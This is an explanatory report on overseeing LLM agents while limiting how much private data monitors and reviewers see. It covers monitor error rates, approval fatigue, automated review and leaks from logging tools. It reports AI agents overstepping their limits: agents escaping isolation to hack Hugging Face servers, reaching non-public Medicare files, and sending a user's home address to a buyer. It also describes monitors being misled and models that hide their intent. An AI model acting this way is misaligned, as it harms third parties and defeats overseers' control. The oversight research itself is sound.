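# Overseeing LLM agents without exposing private data

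## What is oversight of an LLM agent, and why does the overseer see private data?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop. It chooses a next step, calls a tool such as an email account, a database or a web browser, reads the result, and repeats this until it has finished the task. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its wrong answers. The campaign group Privacy International starts from this difference in *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026), and asks what happens when a system with access to browsers, passwords and other people's data finds an unintended way to reach its goal.

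Overseeing an agent means checking what it does and having the power to stop or correct it. The *trace* is the full record of one run: the instructions, the model's reasoning text, its tool calls and their results, and its outputs. A *monitor* is an automated system, often another language model, that reads traces or proposed actions and approves, blocks or flags them. A *reviewer* is a person who examines what the monitor has flagged. The *provider* is the company that runs the model, and the *customer* is the organisation that uses the model for its own agents.

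A monitor can check only the information it has access to, and much of what an office agent handles is information about other people. So a system that guards against the misuse of private data usually has to read private data.

### Checking that keeps pace with the work

Agents work faster than people read, so it is hard for a person to oversee them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that supervision can be expensive enough to defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work on its own. For example, a clinic that pays a clerk to check everything its agent reads and writes might save little compared with having the clerk do the work.

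The alternative is scalable oversight, in which checking grows with the amount of work without a matching growth in human effort. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts how researchers have used the term for two rather different problems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training a model, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. In most office work, overseers lack time more than skill. Any competent clerk can tell whether an email to an insurer is proper, but cannot check thousands of them a day.

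Much research has addressed the shortage of skill. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. Process reward models score each step of a model's reasoning as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, found that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical and that the evidence for step-by-step scoring comes mainly from mathematics and code, where a step often has a checkable answer. Open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company running scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies use a simpler method, in which a second model reads what the first one does and passes doubtful cases to a person.

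That second model can step in at three moments. The first is before an action, when it reads a proposed tool call and lets it through or holds it back. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a mode of Codex, the company's coding agent, in which another model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions, then either prompts the user to confirm or blocks the call.

A monitor can follow the trace as it grows during a run. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) proposes a privacy auditor that watches the whole sequence of steps, because checking only the outcome misses violations along the way. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a related idea in conversation. A second model reads the full exchange between a user and a model that may be trying to manipulate the user, except for that model's private reasoning. Even an off-the-shelf second model cut the manipulator's success rate significantly.

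A monitor can work from logs after an agent has acted. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed millions of past runs, including their reasoning text, to find out how the behaviour had developed.

The timing of oversight affects how much privacy is lost. A check before an action can, in principle, examine only that action and keep no record of it. A review afterwards needs a stored trace, and some laws require keeping one.

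### What one trace holds

A clinic might use an agent to handle its insurance correspondence. An insurer emails to ask for the date of a patient's knee operation so that it can settle a claim. The agent reads the email, searches the patient database, opens the chart, finds the date, writes a two-line reply and sends it. The agent has worked correctly, and the insurer has learned only the date.

The trace of that run holds a good deal more:

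- the clinic's standing instructions to the agent, with staff names and the rules for dealing with insurers;
- the insurer's email, with the patient's name, date of birth and policy number;
- the search and its results, among them two other patients with the same surname;
- the whole chart, because the database tool returns charts whole: diagnoses, medication, a note about a spell of depression, a mother's breast cancer under "family history", a daughter's telephone number;
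- the agent's reasoning text, which may repeat any of this;
- the draft, the final email and the mail server's confirmation.

The example is invented, but *AgentRaft* (2026) describes the same pattern in a commercial agent. A user wants to email an auditor one payment date from a transaction log. The tool that reads the file returns the full record, including sensitive financial details, and the auditor can receive far more than the date. *AgentRaft* calls this data over-exposure and focuses on what reaches the outside recipient. For oversight, the problem begins earlier, because the full record is already in the trace even if the agent sends only the date.

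Several people in the clinic's trace never agreed to use an agent. The patient may have signed something, but the mother, the daughter and the two namesakes did not. Researchers use the term interdependent privacy for cases like this, where information that one person hands over is also about others. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how language models handle such cases, which earlier tests had not separated from cases about a single person. The same thing happens outside offices. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips (2026), Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, points out that an agent that reads your inbox also reads what your friends and family sent you.

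### Where an agent touches data

The more places an agent reaches, the more its trace can hold. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) survey research on agents and privacy and group it by where the data sits. They identify six "data surfaces", each of which leaks in a different way.

| Surface | What is sensitive there | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Rows, columns, table names, query results | The chart, and the query that shows whom the agent looked up |
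| Files | Records, fields, the text of documents | A scanned referral letter, a spreadsheet of unpaid claims |
| Searchable document collections | Passages, their numerical codes, search scores | Old letters to insurers that the agent consults for wording |
| Tools and outside services | What the agent passes in, what comes back, side effects | The text and address of the email, and the sending of it |
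| Agent memory | Stored facts, past results, user history | A note that this patient disputes bills |
| Messages between agents | The messages and any shared context | A question to a separate billing agent |

Table and column names can be sensitive even without any patient's data, because they reveal what an organisation records about people. A file usually has no access rules for its individual parts, so an agent that can open it can read all of it. Document collections often store each passage as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and attackers can reconstruct the text from those numbers. The agent's memory persists between sessions, so a fact it noted while working for one user can turn up in a session with another.

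Lahjouji and Colaco's main point is that privacy can no longer be protected at a single checkpoint. A chatbot's answer could be filtered, but an agent passes sensitive data through queries, retrieved rows, tool arguments and reasoning text long before it gives an answer. Someone with access to one of those points can read data that the final output never reveals. They list a compromised tool, another agent and a logging system among the places where this can happen. Monitors get their material from logging systems, and monitoring systems have leaked data.

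However, Lahjouji and Colaco also call for monitors that inspect the queries, tool arguments, memory writes and messages between agents, because an audit that inspects only the final answer misses much of the leakage. They describe building such monitors as a largely unaddressed problem. The difficulty is that a monitor would be most useful in the places where a new reader learns the most. The survey nearly makes this point when it discusses agents that check an organisation's data handling. The checking agent's own access becomes the risk, and the survey suggests auditing that agent too and limiting its access to what the compliance task requires.

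### The monitor as a new recipient

Two older ideas from data protection and database research help limit exposure. Data minimisation means collecting, showing and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose. Access control determines who may open which data, based on a person's role, the attributes of the person and the record, or the purpose of the access. Both work reasonably well when applied to the agent. The clinic can have its database tool return a date instead of a chart, and bar the insurance agent from psychotherapy notes.

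Data minimization and access control work less well on the monitor. What counts as minimal depends on the purpose, and the monitor's purpose differs from the agent's. The agent needs one date, but a monitor that has to tell whether the date is right and belongs to the right patient may need to see more. Access control fails because the clinic's permissions apply to the chart in the database, while the trace contains a copy stored somewhere else. The people who can open that copy may be software engineers who would never get access to the chart.

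With public surveillance in mind, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed a different test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*: information should flow as the norms of its original setting allow. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) lists five things that one must specify before judging a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Such conditions include consent, confidentiality, legal compulsion and sale.

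A patient describes symptoms to a doctor in confidence, and the clinic gives the insurer a treatment date because the claim requires it. People broadly know what to expect of both flows. When the agent's trace goes to a monitor, the information is still about the patient, but the sender is office software and the recipient is a service the patient has never heard of, perhaps run by another company. The monitor receives the patient's chart, while the insurer receives only a date. The patient also spoke to the doctor in confidence, without being told about a monitor. This is a new flow, and the norms for the other two do not settle whether it is acceptable.

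A monitor that reads the chart can raise a new privacy concern even though the agent was already entitled to read it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that pass private data to third-party add-ons, sets out the rule that permission to use data for a task does not include permission to transfer it to somebody else. For example, a postal address is appropriate when arranging a delivery but may be inappropriate in a request for product support. The rule applies directly to a monitor that another company operates. It has less force where the clinic runs the monitor on its own machines, though even there a human reviewer is a new reader.

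Asking for consent in advance does not help the clinic much either. The agent chooses what to look up as it works, so, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) observes, nobody knows beforehand which documents it will access. A consent form could describe only vaguely what the monitor would see.

The new flow may still be justified. Nissenbaum favors established norms by default but accepts a new practice if it proves better once we weigh the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Those purposes matter a great deal in health care, where patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away. That is a reason against a monitor with many readers, but equally a reason for one that stops the agent from sending a chart to the wrong insurer.

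Nissenbaum also denies that privacy is the same as minimisation. On this view, a flow of data is not harmful in itself, and one that serves security can be appropriate, so more monitoring need not mean less privacy. But judging whether a flow is appropriate requires norms, and few are settled for software that reads medical charts to supervise other software. Until such norms are settled, minimisation is probably the more practical guide, though a crude one.

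The five-part scheme doesn't easily accommodate a further worry about what the recipient does with the information later. Nissenbaum says Anupam Datta's formal work has increasingly persuaded her that "use" belongs on the list too. For example, a company that collects traces for safety could later want them for training models. How long the company keeps them also matters, and a monitor can affect that. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compared providers' policies as of September 2025. If consumers had opted out of training, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, deleted their ordinary conversations after 30 days. If its safety classifiers flagged a prompt, the company could keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A flag, even a mistaken one, could therefore lead the company to keep private data much longer.

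### Why demand for monitoring grew in 2026

Companies still have strong reasons to want more monitoring. OpenAI's account of the July break-in, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes how agents in cybersecurity tests used an internal software server to exchange messages and reach the internet, although many of them were supposed to be cut off from both the internet and one another. The agents then ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI called this a "warning shot" and promised to use significantly more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning.

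Other cases became public around the same time. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that in June an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a statistics site of Australia's public health insurance scheme. Privacy International lists similar behaviour at Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and in British government tests.

Showing overseers more data may not be enough, because they can miss the warning signs they already have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI as early as 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI says one internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the people leading the response in July. The alert that finally exposed the agents, on 19 July, concerned unusual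 use of login credentials, and raising it did not require anyone to read a private document.

OpenAI later tested its automatic reviewer on runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but the test used only runs already known to be bad, so it cannot show how often the reviewer would also stop harmless work. These runs were also hacking exercises, so monitoring them more closely affected few people's privacy, and we cannot assume that would be true in a clinic.

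The number of people who can read traces is also growing. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees'. There are good reasons to let outsiders check a company's claims, but wherever their access includes customers' traces, it also lets more people read them.

An overseer can catch some failures only by looking at the content. Grantham-Philips reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto reviewer of consumer technology, let Muse, Meta's new agent, sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer his home address, and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" when the buyer arrived late at night. Robb had given Muse "always allow" permissions and the address was in his Marketplace profile, so Muse had not broken into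 anything. A monitor that checked only permissions would have let Muse send the address. To catch the failure, a monitor would have had to detect that Muse was sending a home address to a stranger and that Robb had not approved the sale.

### Two requirements

A design for overseeing the clinic's agent therefore has to catch most harmful actions early enough to prevent or limit the harm, without flagging so much harmless work that reviewers stop paying attention. It also has to add little exposure of private data. The clinic has already accepted that the agent reads the chart, so the added exposure depends on how many other people or machines can read the chart because of the monitoring, how much of it they see, how long the copy lasts and what else they may do with it.

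Oversight and privacy are each easy to achieve alone. A monitor can avoid exposing anyone by reading nothing, or have the best possible chance of noticing trouble by being allowed to read and keep everything. The false alarm rate, the share of harmless runs or actions that a monitor flags, affects both. Each false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and may also needlessly show the reviewer private data, such as a patient's chart.

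## How much can people check, and how much private data does automated screening send them?

The most direct way to oversee an agent is to have its user read each message before it goes out. In a survey of 300 adults in the United States, reported in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 63.7% said they would rather review an agent's reply than let the agent send it automatically. The study also found that such reviewing protected privacy poorly.

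### What people notice in an agent's draft

Each participant got one of six everyday situations, with invented emails, calendars and notes. In one, the participant had to answer a friend who wanted help with a job opening, and the notes included a rival candidate's traumatic experience. In another, the participant was a therapist writing a Facebook post about recovery treatment. Participants first wrote their own message, then saw an agent's message and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers didn't mention privacy until after this step. They then listed the sensitive details in the agent's message, explained who would receive them and whom they concerned, and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

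The leakage rate measures what share of the details a participant rated harmful appears in a given message. It averaged 15.7% in people's own drafts. In the messages they chose, it rose to 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version, and to 38.4% if it does not. The higher figure is probably closer to real use, where the agent's message goes out unless somebody objects.

The experiment shows how often people let a leak through. It cannot show how often agents leak, because the researchers picked cases in which the agent's message contained every sensitive detail. Participants may have taken less care with invented data than they would with their own. But they had also just written their own version of the message, which Zhang and colleagues think made them more alert than an ordinary user. The researchers also excluded 167 of 467 responses, including those from people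 who rushed or could not relate to the situation.

A cluster analysis sorted all but four of the participants into six groups.

| Share of participants | Message they chose | Saw harm once the details were listed? | What lay behind the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.3% | Their own | Yes | Privacy |
| 12.7% | Their own | Yes | Keeping their own voice |
| 7.3% | Their own | No | Keeping their own voice |
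| 21.3% | The agent's, or both | Yes | The agent's message was useful and detailed |
| 19.3% | The agent's, or both | No | The agent's message was useful and detailed |
| 9.7% | Mixed | Yes | Rarely privacy; their own drafts held the same harmful details |

Only the people in the top row did what an overseer should do. The 20% who preferred their own voice also blocked the agent's leaks, but by luck, and they might have accepted messages from an agent that wrote more like them. The 21.3% who accepted a useful message and saw the harm later had leaked 9.6% of what they considered harmful in their own drafts, while the messages they accepted leaked at least 70.6%. They could recognise the harm when somebody pointed it out, so they seem to have lacked attention more than judgement. A reviewer who is asked a narrow question, such as whether a message tells the recipient anything they shouldn't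 know, might do much better than one who is asked whether the message is good. The study did not test that, or trained reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues are also wary of giving the whole job to a model. The situations came from PrivacyLens, a test set that labels details as sensitive according to general social norms. People's own drafts leaked 26.5% of the sensitive details according to those labels, but only 15.7% according to the ratings people gave themselves. Another 64 participants named harmful details that the labels left out. So a model that applied general norms perfectly would still flag disclosures that some people don't mind and miss others that they consider harmful.

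A user's preferences are also a poor guide when the information is about somebody else. Participants tended to rate other people's details as less harmful to disclose than their own, and one of the "therapists" drafted a public post containing all of the patient's information, including the name. The researchers conclude that wider norms should take priority over the user's preferences in such cases. This is the normal situation at the clinic, where the clerk who approves an email to an insurer is not the patient whose chart the agent has read.

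### Approval prompts

An agent that asks permission for every doubtful step may ask dozens of times a day. David Gomes and Travis McPeak of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works by default in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands. Anything else needs the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users frustrated by the approval prompts switch to a mode with no sandbox, or approve commands they don't fully understand. Others write standing permissions that are far too broad. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every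 command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

Both accounts come from companies that offer an automated replacement for the prompts, and neither reports measuring how carefully people read the tenth prompt compared with the first. The standing permissions are firmer evidence than the remarks about attention, because they are choices OpenAI could observe. These people worked at an AI company and presumably understood the risk better than most clerks would.

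One remedy is to interrupt people only when it matters. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is an add-on for agents that use a web browser. A small model on the user's own machine looks for personal information on each page. For highly sensitive information, it pauses the agent and asks the user to allow or deny access. For less sensitive details, it applies a protective default and shows the user a panel without stopping the work. In a laboratory study, 14 people felt that their privacy was at less risk than with an agent that gave no such control, and reported no extra mental effort. The study was small and measured how people felt. Detection accuracy matters because a user who sees few prompts depends heavily on the detector to choose the right ones. The add-on's accuracy averaged 75.4%, although it reached 100% for some kinds of data, including addresses and health information.

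Zhang, Guo and Li cite OpenAI's earlier browser agent, Operator, which stopped and waited for confirmation whenever it detected a potential privacy risk. These stops protected privacy but significantly lowered the share of tasks it completed.

Prompts have one advantage for privacy, because the person who answers them is usually the user, who could already see the data. When a monitor sends a case to a reviewer elsewhere in the organisation or at the provider, someone new reads the data.

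### Letting a model read first

Reviewers of large volumes of agent work have little choice but to use AI. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, it faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team gave much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it. The investigators were left wondering how they could know that the AI had described the other agents' behaviour truthfully.

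Judging how well a monitor screens ordinary traffic requires both its false alarm rate and its *miss rate*, the share of bad runs it lets through. For example, a monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but a false alarm rate of 100%.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, measured both for 22 language models acting as monitors. Their test has 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour. Each bad response has a harmless twin written for the same request, so that a monitor cannot score well by reacting to the topic alone. The samples cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

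- safety and permission violations, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request (1,172 samples);
- sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the question pulls the model toward a wrong answer (962);
- specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in how somebody scores its work instead of doing the work (876).

The researchers checked that the bad samples showed real misbehavior. For sycophancy, they kept only cases where the same model had answered correctly without the hint. For specification gaming, two experts had to agree that the model was gaming the task rather than simply failing at it.

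Performance varied a lot between models, and across most of them, monitors that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms. The open models missed considerably more misbehaviour than the proprietary ones. A clinic that wants to keep its traces on its own machines generally needs an open model that it can run there, so it may have to choose between a monitor that misses more and one that requires sending patients' data to another company.

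Yang and colleagues trained a small open model to detect misbehaviour, using 153,581 examples of misbehaviour and harmless work. It got better at catching misbehaviour like that in the examples, but not reliably better at catching strategies it had not seen.

These results don't carry over directly to office agents. The samples are questions, code and reasoning problems, and include no clinic correspondence. The researchers also tested mainly cheaper models, because a monitor that reads everything has to be affordable. The harmless twins answer requests that invite misbehaviour, so they may be harder to recognise as harmless than ordinary work, and a monitor's false alarm rate could be lower in a real office than on the test. It would still have to be extremely low, because harmless runs vastly outnumber bad ones.

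### A check in daily use

In September 2026 OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously and work across whichever apps a user connects. Their tasks include scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Nobody can sit and watch an agent like that, and the safeguards listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) include a separate check before dots act. Auto-review, which OpenAI built for Codex and also uses internally for persistent agents, shows how such a check can work.

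Codex requests approval for actions outside its sandbox. A second agent approves or denies each request based on the user's intent, the surrounding context, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It gives a reason for each denial so that Codex can look for a safer approach, and the system stops the run after repeated denials. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists sending private data to untrusted destinations among the actions the reviewing agent should block. This agent only takes over decisions that a person would otherwise make, and it gives Codex no new permissions.

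Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where nothing needed approval. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Auto-review therefore reduced the number of interruptions from the 720 that manual approval would have required to three.

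The team measured the catch rate mainly on artificial cases, because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by transferring data that the user had not meant to share. It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent in a web page or file. The 99.3% covers only attacks that run external code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% across all categories of prompt injection, including data tampering, but the team judged most of the additional misses not very serious.

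The evidence on false alarms is weaker than it looks because it treats users' own approvals as correct. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved, which suggests that it wrongly stops fewer than one in a hundred. But the same team says that tired users approve things they do not understand. Auto-review may have been right to stop some of the remaining 0.9%, and it may have repeated users' mistakes when it approved some of the 99.1%.

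Auto-review is also designed to skip actions that the sandbox already allows. If the clinic lets its agent send email without approval, Auto-review would not check an email with the wrong patient's chart attached. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled Auto-review into approving bad commands, and that it offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. They recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside it, including monitoring of the model's reasoning, which would again show a monitor more of the trace.

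### How many harmless traces reach reviewers

Suppose a hospital group's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are bad (these numbers and the rates below are invented but plausible). A monitor reads every run and sends the ones it flags to reviewers. If it catches 90% of the bad runs and falsely flags 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers open 9 bad traces and about 1,000 harmless ones each day. More than 99% of the traces they open therefore contain nothing wrong.

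In general, if there are *N* runs, a share *p* of them is bad, the monitor catches a share *r* of the bad ones and its false alarm rate is *f*, then reviewers open

*N* × *p* × *r* bad traces and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* harmless ones.

Since *p* is tiny, the second term is almost exactly *N* × *f*. So the number of innocent people's records that reviewers read depends on the false alarm rate and hardly at all on how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. Reviewers would open one more trace if the monitor also caught the tenth bad run, but 500 fewer if its false alarm rate fell by half. For half of the opened traces to be bad, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of the rate in the example.

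Reviewing 1,009 traces at five minutes each takes 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a working day. A higher false alarm rate also exposes more private data. The clinic trace described earlier held details of five people besides the staff, so a thousand traces like it would expose details of about 5,000 people a day.

The number of false alarms is a crude measure of how much private data reviewers see, because it treats every trace as equally sensitive. A monitor that looks for privacy violations will tend to flag runs that handle a lot of private data, so the traces it wrongly sends to reviewers are probably more sensitive than average. Limiting what reviewers may open or redacting flagged traces can reduce what each false alarm reveals, but doesn't change the number of false alarms.

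Published rates may refer to actions or to whole runs. Because a run contains many actions, a rate far below 1% per action can exceed 1% per run. In OpenAI's example, Auto-review denied seven of 10,000 actions, or 0.07%. If a run has 20 actions and each has an independent 0.07% chance of being denied, about 1.4% of runs will contain at least one denial, or some 1,400 runs a day at the hospital group. Auto-review sends most denials back to the agent and the rest to the user, so they need not expose anything to a stranger. A system that opened a reviewer's case for each denial would expose more than the one in the hospital example.

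### Adding a second monitor

A hospital group could put a second monitor between the first one and the reviewers. The second monitor would read only about 1,009 traces instead of 100,000, so it could be a larger and slower model. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and at understanding what the user wanted. Suppose the second monitor passes on 95% of the bad runs it receives and 10% of the harmless ones.

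| Stage | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Share that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Passed on by the second monitor | about 8.6 | about 100 | 7.9% |

Reviewers now open about 109 traces a day instead of 1,009, but an average of 0.45 more bad runs go undetected each day, or roughly one every two days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the bad runs do. Missing one wrongly addressed email every two days might be acceptable if it spares 900 harmless traces a day from inspection, but missing a deleted patient database would not be.

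However, a hospital would probably measure the second monitor's 95% and 10% rates on a general set of test runs, while the table applies them to runs that the first monitor has already flagged. That is correct only if the two monitors make their mistakes independently, which there is good reason to doubt. A harmless run that one language model flags usually has something suspicious about it, and the same thing may well mislead another.

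Suppose 300 of the 1,000 false alarms would look bad to any model, perhaps because a doctor properly sent a full chart to an outside specialist. The second monitor passes on all 300, plus 10% of the other 700, so reviewers open 370 harmless traces instead of 100. The 300 are also likely to expose the most private data, since they looked suspicious because a full chart was leaving the hospital.

The assumption matters much more for privacy than for safety. If each monitor's overall error rates stay fixed but their mistakes overlap as much or as little as arithmetic permits, the number of bad runs that reach reviewers ranges only from 8.5 to 9, while the number of harmless runs ranges from 0 to 1,000. So a hospital could be quite confident that its two monitors would catch most misbehaviour, but have almost no idea how many patients' records its reviewers would read.

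The evidence on overlap is indirect. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which verdicts depended strongly on which model did the monitoring, which suggests that two different models would cancel some of each other's false alarms. But their training experiment suggests that two monitors trained on the same known tricks could both miss a new one. That would not hurt this arrangement much, because a run that the first monitor misses never reaches the second, but it would limit the benefit of adding a second monitor to catch more.

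Monitors that look at different things should overlap less than two that read the same trace. The talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* recommends combining such monitors. One might read the model's reasoning, another its internal activity, another the proposed action and another the finished output. Adding a monitor with a different view may protect privacy by clearing more harmless runs before a person sees them, but it may also require data that the first monitor did not need.

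The hospital could measure the overlap by having people label a sample of the first monitor's false alarms and then checking how many of these the second monitor passes on, but the people labelling them would have to open them, which exposes private data. Finding out what the monitors miss is even harder. In the example, the first monitor leaves one bad run among almost 99,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who opened 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Artificial traces are useful because real misbehaviour is rare, and they also avoid exposing patient data, but a false alarm rate measured on invented patients may not hold for real ones.

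## How have monitoring systems themselves leaked data?

The hospital group in the last example runs its agents 100,000 times a day, and with a single monitor its reviewers open about 1,000 traces a day. If the group also keeps every trace for 30 days, it stores three million. An intruder who copied them all would have as many traces as the reviewers open in eight years, and a lower false alarm rate would not reduce the number stored.

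Private data can get out of a monitoring system by at least six routes.

| Route | Who gains access | What they can read |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the monitoring software | An outside attacker, or staff who may read the logs but not everything that ends up in them | Anything from one password to all the traces in an account |
| Compromise of a supplier | Criminals who plant code in software that the organisation installs | Passwords and keys on the machine, then whatever these open |
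| Misuse by insiders | Reviewers, engineers and administrators, at the organisation or at its monitoring company | Any trace their accounts can open |
| Reuse for another purpose | The organisation that holds the traces, or a company it shares them with | Potentially the whole store |
| Legal compulsion | Courts, police, the other side in a lawsuit | Whatever still exists when the order arrives |
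| Inference from combined records | Anyone who holds two or more sets of records | Facts that no single set reveals |

Companies and security researchers have published detailed accounts of how the first two routes affected AI tools. Some describe actual thefts, while others describe flaws that researchers found, which show only what an attacker could have read.

### Flaws with no known theft

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that sits between an organisation's own software and the AI models it uses. Many teams run it to put models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others behind one interface, with budgets and logging (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). A gateway is also a convenient place for guardrails, which are automatic checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. For example, a clinic might write one that blocks prompts containing patients'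 names.

A request to a model carries headers, lines of technical information that travel with the text. One of them can contain an API key, which works like a password for programs. LiteLLM kept the headers for use during the call and never meant to log them. However, it did log the result of each guardrail, and it failed to strip the headers from that result first. According to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), dated 18 March, a leak required three conditions:

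1. a custom guardrail returned the whole request, or another object containing the secret headers, instead of a minimal result;
2. LiteLLM logged the guardrail's response in the standard way;
3. somebody had access to the resulting logs or traces.

The third condition is nearly always true, since people keep logs in order to read them. In this case, the readers were administrators who could open the spending logs and anyone with access to the system that collected the organisation's technical traces. LiteLLM rated the flaw as high severity, even though it did not give outsiders access or let one customer reach another's data directly. A colleague who was only supposed to look at costs could have found a working key and used it to do whatever its owner could do.

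LiteLLM gave the duration as "unknown" and told users to replace any credentials that might have reached the logs. It also advised them to give people only the log access they need. The leak could occur only in organisations that had added custom guardrails, which are a type of safety check.

Developers use LangChain's LangSmith service to record and inspect their agents' traces. Researchers at Miggo Security found a flaw in it (CVE-2026-25750) that could let an attacker take over a user's account. LangSmith's website failed to check where it was sending the credential that keeps a user logged in. An attacker who obtained the credential had five minutes to use it, which may be enough time for a program to copy many traces.

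LangSmith lets customers mask chosen inputs and outputs, but traces often retain the raw details of tool calls because developers need them to find errors. An intruder could have read database queries, customer records and source code in the traces. Miggo warns that the data returned by tools may include health or financial information. If the clinic used such a service, the intruder could have read a patient's chart without accessing the patient database.

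Miggo reported the flaw on 1 December 2025, and by 20 December LangChain had fixed both its cloud service and the version that customers run themselves. LangChain said in its advisory of 7 January 2026 that it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. An attack could still have gone unnoticed, because an intruder using a stolen session can look much like the real user. The case also shows a trade-off for a clinic deciding whether to host its own monitoring. Every user of the cloud service was vulnerable at once, but LangChain could protect them all with one update, while organisations running their own copies had to install the fix themselves.

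A second LangSmith flaw, CVE-2026-41182, let streamed output bypass the redaction that customers had set up. Many models stream their answers, meaning they send the text in pieces as they produce it. A clinic that had set up redaction might have believed its stored answers were clean when they still contained patients' names. This kind of flaw can expose data without any attacker, because everyone who normally opens the traces can read the unredacted text.

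### Thefts through a supplier

On 24 March 2026, six days after LiteLLM's guardrail report, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which programmers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the altered versions contained code that searched the machine it ran on for database passwords, cloud service keys and other secrets, then encrypted them and sent them to a server outside the company's control. The attack did not affect people using LiteLLM's own cloud service or its official packaged image.

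LiteLLM says the altered versions were online for about 40 minutes, but an NHS England record cited in The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* implies three hours.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that it ran as part of its automated build process. The attackers had already tampered with Trivy. A scanner that runs inside a build system can reach the secrets stored there, which in this case included credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. A monitor that reads an agent's traces likewise has access to data an attacker would want.

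The best-known victim of the LiteLLM attack is Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its contractors.

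Mercor has confirmed less than Lapsus$ has claimed, and did not answer specific questions about the claims. Nolan found it unclear how the gang had obtained the data. Reports also differ on how much data the gang claimed to have, with The Record putting it at hundreds of gigabytes.

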